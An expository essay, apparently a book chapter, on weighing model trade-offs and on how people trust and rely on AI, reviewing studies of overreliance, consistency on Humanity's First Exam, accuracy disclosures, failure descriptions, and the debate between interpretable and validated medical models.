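Choosing the lower-scoring model is a mistake if the team could have fixed the better model's drawback another way. Booking.com stored answers and GitHub used a custom model, each reducing a delay that might have ruled out a better model. A hospital today that used a weak model because it was readable, without trying a readable model that was also accurate, would be accepting bad predictions needlessly.

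A temporary disruption also should not outweigh a permanent gain. Users can relearn a model's weaknesses, and a developer who refuses every incompatible update will eventually leave them with a much worse product. The developer could combine several improvements into one announced update, so that users relearn only once.

Choosing a simpler, less accurate model is hardest to excuse when nobody inspects it. The pneumonia researchers gave up accuracy so that doctors could read the model and object to it. If no doctor ever does, patients get less accurate predictions and no benefit from the model's simplicity.

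Teams can easily talk themselves into any of these mistakes, because most of the terms in the sum are estimates and people tend to estimate in favour of the model they already like. A written record makes this harder. For the imaginary ranker, after the work to speed it up, it might look like this:

| Entry | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of better ranking | +0.3% of conversions | Live test, users with the model's answers against users whose answers the site ignored |
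| Cost of a 6% slowdown | −0.1% of conversions | Same test, ignored answers against no model |
| Upkeep | $250,000 a year, or 0.25% of commission | One engineer |
| Rare failures | No difference assumed | Both rankers choose from the same hotels |
| Decision | Keep the old ranker | Expected loss of $50,000 a year |
| Reconsider if | The slowdown falls below 3%, or upkeep below $200,000 | Break-even points |

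The first two rows should also have confidence intervals, because the decision could reverse if a gain estimated at 0.3% is really 0.6%. The "basis" column lets a colleague challenge a particular number instead of the conclusion. The last row records when to revisit the decision, which a later team will need if the people who made it have left. Shankar and colleagues heard from engineers who had inherited limits and checks from someone who had left and could not tell what the numbers were for.

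A published record can be much shorter. Moonshot gave the score with and without its cuts, so anyone can work out how much hacking ability the company removed and argue about whether it was enough. The rejected model is also worth keeping, because the team can score it on new data or run it for a small random share of users to find out whether the old estimates still hold. Booking.com measured its 0.5% loss in 2019 or earlier, on the phones and connections of the time. A travel site that wanted to rely on that figure now would have to slow down its own pages and count the bookings again.

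## Trust in measured performance and in understood behaviour

People who use a deployed model still have to decide whether to follow each answer. A doctor may trust a model because it was 95% accurate in tests, because a year of use has taught her when it goes wrong, or because she can see how it works. Researchers have tested each of these reasons for trust, mostly by measuring whether people then make better decisions.

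### Trust and appropriate reliance

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable action. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so researchers have to measure people's responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is correct on 80 of them. Ann and Ben each follow its advice 80 times. Ann follows 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so she is correct on 92 cases. Ben follows 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so he is correct on 68, fewer than if he had always followed the model. Yet they follow it equally often, and both might rate their trust in it at seven out of ten in a survey.

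*Behavioral Indicators* tested how far plausible false statements planted in a chatbot's answers influenced people's finished work. The 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those who adopted more of the false statements tended not to read the task carefully and to paste in whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the same chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted the statement anyway.

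Self-reported reliance may therefore be a poor proxy for actual reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the relationship between the two as an open question and studies it in people who use a language model to check facts.

### What a high average hides

A user cannot tell from a model's average accuracy which answers to doubt, or whether the model will give the same answer tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly.

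The exam also has a stricter score, which counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right on every attempt. On this score the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models solved most families at least some of the time but very few consistently.

A model passes a family only if it answers correctly on all 16 tries, four at each of four variants. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of families. The best models passed 86%, so their errors must cluster in certain families. A 3% error rate means about one wrong answer for every two families, and all of these errors fall in the 14% of families that the models failed, so a failed family had on average three or four wrong answers out of 16.

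At this rate, a single try can mislead a user. The user will probably see a right answer and conclude that the model can do such questions. A user who sees a wrong answer may conclude that it can't, although the five best models could solve every family given several tries.

Knowing the main kind of error is of limited help in choosing which answers to check. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, so a user might check every answer about a picture. But *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include one. The user would be checking 58% of the answers to catch roughly three quarters of the errors, which is only somewhat better than checking at random.

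The exam understates how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because its designers started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Many uses don't need perfect consistency. A person who asks for ten ideas for a birthday present loses nothing if one is silly. Consistency matters more in automated work. If each step of a task has an independent 97% chance of success and nobody corrects mistakes, a task with 23 steps will fail more often than it succeeds.

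### Two models with the same accuracy

Errors do less damage when people can predict them. Suppose an insurer can choose among three models that copy handwritten claim forms into a database. Each gets 900 of 1,000 forms right, and 100 of the forms are in pencil. Model A fails on every pencil form and on no others. Model B fails on 80 of the pencil forms and 20 of the rest. Model C's errors are scattered at random, so about 10 of them are on pencil forms. A clerk can check and correct a form for $1, while an uncaught error costs $20 to fix.

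| Model | Cost if the clerk checks nothing | Cost if the clerk checks pencil forms | Cost if the clerk checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| B | $2,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| C | $2,000 | $1,900 | $1,000 |

The insurer's lowest possible cost is $100 with model A and $1,000 with model C. A model with scattered errors would have to be 99.5% accurate to be as cheap as model A, which is 90% accurate. However, the insurer saves this money only if the clerk knows the pattern in model A's errors and can recognise the forms that fit it. If model A failed on forms filled in by left-handed people, which the clerk couldn't identify, it would be no more useful than model C.

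A mental model is a person's working idea of when a system will be right or wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how easily people form a correct one. It used the same defect-spotting game as the study of updates, in which workers gain 4 cents for accepting the AI's advice when it is right and lose 16 for accepting it when it is wrong. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

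Workers learned when to overrule the AI, but their progress was uneven. In one game, the AI failed on all small circles. One worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned about those. The worker made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour didn't matter. After about 45 rounds, this worker made few mistakes.

Simple failure patterns were easier to learn. Workers earned more when the AI failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

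Randomness made the most difference. When the AI failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted a pattern and never on any others, more and more workers learned to make the right choice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, only about half of the workers made the right choice, and they hardly improved with practice. The payoffs may be part of the reason. Accepting advice on an object outside the pattern now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent, instead of 4. Workers who rightly accepted it still lost 16 cents about one time in seven, which must have felt like a mistake.

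The AI in these games was only a set of rules, so its age hardly matters, and the results are mainly about how people learn. They are discouraging for users of current language models, because the models' errors on *Humanity's First Exam* look more like those in the last version of the game than those in the first.

### What people do with a stated accuracy

Users who have not yet learned how a model behaves may know only the accuracy its developer reports. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how such figures influence people. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 of the 40 cases, they learned how often they and the model had been right.

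In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions, but some heard that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others heard nothing about its accuracy. Those who heard 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. Among people who had first disagreed with the model, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. After everyone learned that the model had been right in 16 of the first 20 cases, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

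A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated accuracy still had an effect after participants learned that the model had been right in all of the first 20 cases, but had no detectable effect after they learned it had been right in only 11. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of cases in the first half, and its predictions in the second half were the same for everyone. Its accuracy in the first half influenced how often people followed its predictions in the second, whether they had been told the model was 50% or 90% accurate.

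Participants were right to ignore a claim of 90% accuracy after seeing 11 right answers out of 20, since a model that accurate would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 such sets. They may have given too much weight to milder evidence, such as 16 right out of 20. That record has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, while the stated figures came from tests on 500 people and had standard errors of about 1 to 2 points. The stated figure was a much better guide if the new cases resembled the test cases, but participants had no way to know whether they did, and most users of real products don't either.

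These experiments measured how often people followed the model, and Ann and Ben show that this differs from whether people followed it at the right times. Predicting the outcomes of strangers' dates for a few dollars also involves much lower stakes than medicine, and Yin and colleagues warn that larger stakes might well have an effect.

### Telling people where a model fails

Developers can describe a model's weaknesses so that users don't have to discover them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI's answers, and 25 had the answers plus notes about the AI's weaknesses. A note might state that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews with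 more than three exclamation marks.

The AI was a set of prepared answers. It was right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, but the researchers told participants that it was 90%.

| Task | Accuracy with AI and notes, compared with working alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | +14 points | +6 to +22 |
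| Birds | +8 points | 0 to +16 |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | |

Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the notes than with the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks, so the table does not isolate the value of the notes. The clearest evidence for them comes from two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI. Those who also had the notes did about as well as people working alone, so the notes seem to have prevented the harm.

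In the review task, people with the notes did no better on the reviews that the notes described. If they had followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the described ones, they would have been right in 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 cases, or 87%. Instead they averaged less than 73%, the score for accepting every AI answer. Reversing can help because there are only two possible answers, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notes did not make clear enough what to do. An instruction such as "Choose the opposite answer for this kind of review" might have worked better, though people may be reluctant to follow it when they have no opinion of their own about the review.

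The notes had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again, even though people relied on it more appropriately on the woodpeckers. Yin and colleagues had found that reported trust and behaviour changed together, so surveys may detect a change in how much people rely on a model but miss a change in when they rely on it.

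### Expecting a capable model to be capable everywhere

Most people learn about a chatbot by asking it a few things and guessing what else it can do. We do the same with people, and it usually works, because someone who can do calculus can also add. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example where this kind of guess fails. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model can answer every question the first can, and more. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable ones it gets wrong.

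If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets only the arithmetic and answers all 100 correctly. The second gets all 300 and answers 200 correctly, so its accuracy in use is 67%. The second model is still more useful if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. If a wrong answer does more harm, the first model is the better choice despite being weaker, because people know when to use it.

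To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. Usually the second question was irrelevant and people did not change their minds. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and used its predictions in place of people's to compare eight chatbots. For each question, the score was

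belief that the answer is right, if it was right; α × (1 − that belief), if it was wrong

The total is divided by the highest possible score. A higher α represents a more cautious user. With α = 1, the user relies on answers that have at least a 50% chance of being right, and with α = 99, only on those with at least 99%.

GPT-4 had the highest score for the least cautious user, at 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. For the most cautious user, GPT-4 had the lowest score, at 0.379, below Alpaca's 0.392. The paper concludes that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

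The evidence for this conclusion is thin. With α = 99, wrong answers make up almost the whole score, so a score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for Alpaca's. With 500 pairs of questions, a gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

The scores also suggest, perhaps more importantly, that seeing one answer may have hardly helped people predict the next. If people gave every answer a 62% chance of being right, a model that was right 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 0.57, for the least cautious user, which is about what GPT-4 scored. People also had trouble predicting answers to similar questions. Llama 2 tracked the players' positions correctly in a story about a football match, then failed on a second story with almost the same wording.

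Both models are obsolete, and their ranking is only of historical interest. But newer models, which can prove famous theorems yet miscount coffee mugs, are at least as hard to predict from a few examples. No comparable experiment has yet shown whether experience with newer models has made people's expectations more accurate.

### When understanding does not help

If people rely on models badly because they don't understand them, a natural remedy is to show them how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others had a "black box" model whose formula was hidden.

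People who could see a short formula were better at predicting what the model would predict. But there was no evidence that they followed its predictions more closely than people with the black box, or benefited more from following them. They were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. For example, a formula that adds a fixed amount for every bathroom will badly overprice a tiny apartment with three bathrooms, and anyone who can see the formula has the information to explain why. The researchers suspect that participants were too busy taking in the numbers to notice that the apartment was odd.

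A model that is readable in principle can also be too long to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what supposedly readable models would predict. The more arithmetic operations a model required, the less accurate people were.

*From Use to Oversight* found a similar problem with a writing assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. In the experiment, 48 people received different descriptions of the assistant, then used it to write a cover letter. People whose description covered its inner structure understood it better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Feeling that they understood the assistant may have made them less watchful, though the sample was small.

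Explanations of individual answers can also lead people to accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging whether a review was favourable and answering questions from a law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but made them more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

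Explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's answers without making their final decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and people accept 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They end up right when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, which happens in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%, of cases. If explanations raise those acceptance rates to 97% and 68%, people end up right in 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 32%, which is again 84%. A company that measured only acceptance would count the explanations as a success.

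Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and AI working together. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy, even a brighter "accept" button. Bansal and colleagues ruled this out by choosing an AI about as accurate as a human.

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the answer. A quotation with a page number does this because looking up the page is quicker than reading the book. A language model can argue as fluently for a false claim as for a true one, so a fluent paragraph about why a claim is true doesn't help people check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that research on explanations and reliance has produced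 conflicting findings. It studies explanations that describe how the evidence relates to the model's uncertainty, rather than defending the verdict. In principle, people can use these to decide when to look more closely.

### Readable models or tested ones

Some researchers think people should use only models they can read, at least where mistakes are serious. Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should do this, because a readable model is often just as accurate and lets people find faults that nobody thought to test for. Many practitioners also prefer what they can understand, including the managers who choose simple surrogates because they can see why the number rose.

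The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. They trust both drugs because of their results. London adds that many convincing medical theories have turned out to be false, so he thinks hospitals should judge a model by carefully testing its accuracy in the setting where they plan to use it.

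Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They criticise explanations that other software produces after a black-box model has given its answer. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show which part of the lung influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. Doctors will tend to assume that it detected whatever they would have looked for. The paper recommends thorough validation in place of such explanations.

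Both sides reject explanations added to a black box, in Rudin's case because an explanation that matched the model exactly would be the model. They disagree about whether people need to be able to read a model that has already done well in good tests.

Experts who inspect a model's reasoning can miss an error that they share, as an episode from cardiology shows. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, reasoning that this would prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Most cardiologists would have approved a readable model that recommended these drugs, because it would have agreed with a belief that only a trial could show was wrong.

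The obvious case against relying on tests is the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective. London could fairly reply that the model would have passed only a weak test, on stored records, and that a trial would have measured what happened to patients. But a trial's overall result is also an average. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have asthma, and that the model's advice saves 10 lives among the other 950 but causes 7 deaths among those with asthma. The trial would show a net gain of 3 lives, and the hospital might adopt the model without noticing that a simple correction would save 7 more.

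Trials also take time, and a model may change before the results are in. The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening took almost five years to produce its main results. Aspirin has not changed in a century, but a company may update a chatbot every few months. A trial of last year's version is some evidence about this year's, but how much depends on what the company changed.

On balance, London and Ghassemi's group have the better argument about whether a model works. If patients do clearly better with a black box than with a readable model in good trials of both, it is hard to justify using the readable model. Rudin has the better argument about finding faults before anyone gets hurt, provided the model is small enough to follow and an expert takes the time to read it. The apartment experiments instead tested whether ordinary users benefit from seeing a formula while they work. A developer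 could therefore have specialists read the model before launch without showing its formula to every user.

Users seem to benefit more from knowing where a model fails, and they can know that without understanding its internal workings. OpenAI's testers could not see how GPT-4o worked internally, but they knew its behaviour well enough to sense that something was off. A developer writes notes like those in the bird experiment by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of case, so understanding behaviour in this sense means measuring performance in finer detail.

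Detecting small differences in accuracy takes a lot of data. A developer needs about 700 cases of each kind to distinguish 85% accuracy from 90%, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. A developer who compares 100 kinds of case will also find two or three that look significantly worse by chance, and should check them on new data before warning anybody. Large weaknesses, like those in the bird experiment, are much easier to find, and users most need to know about them. An update can change which cases the model gets wrong, so the developer also has to repeat the measurements and revise the notes after each one.
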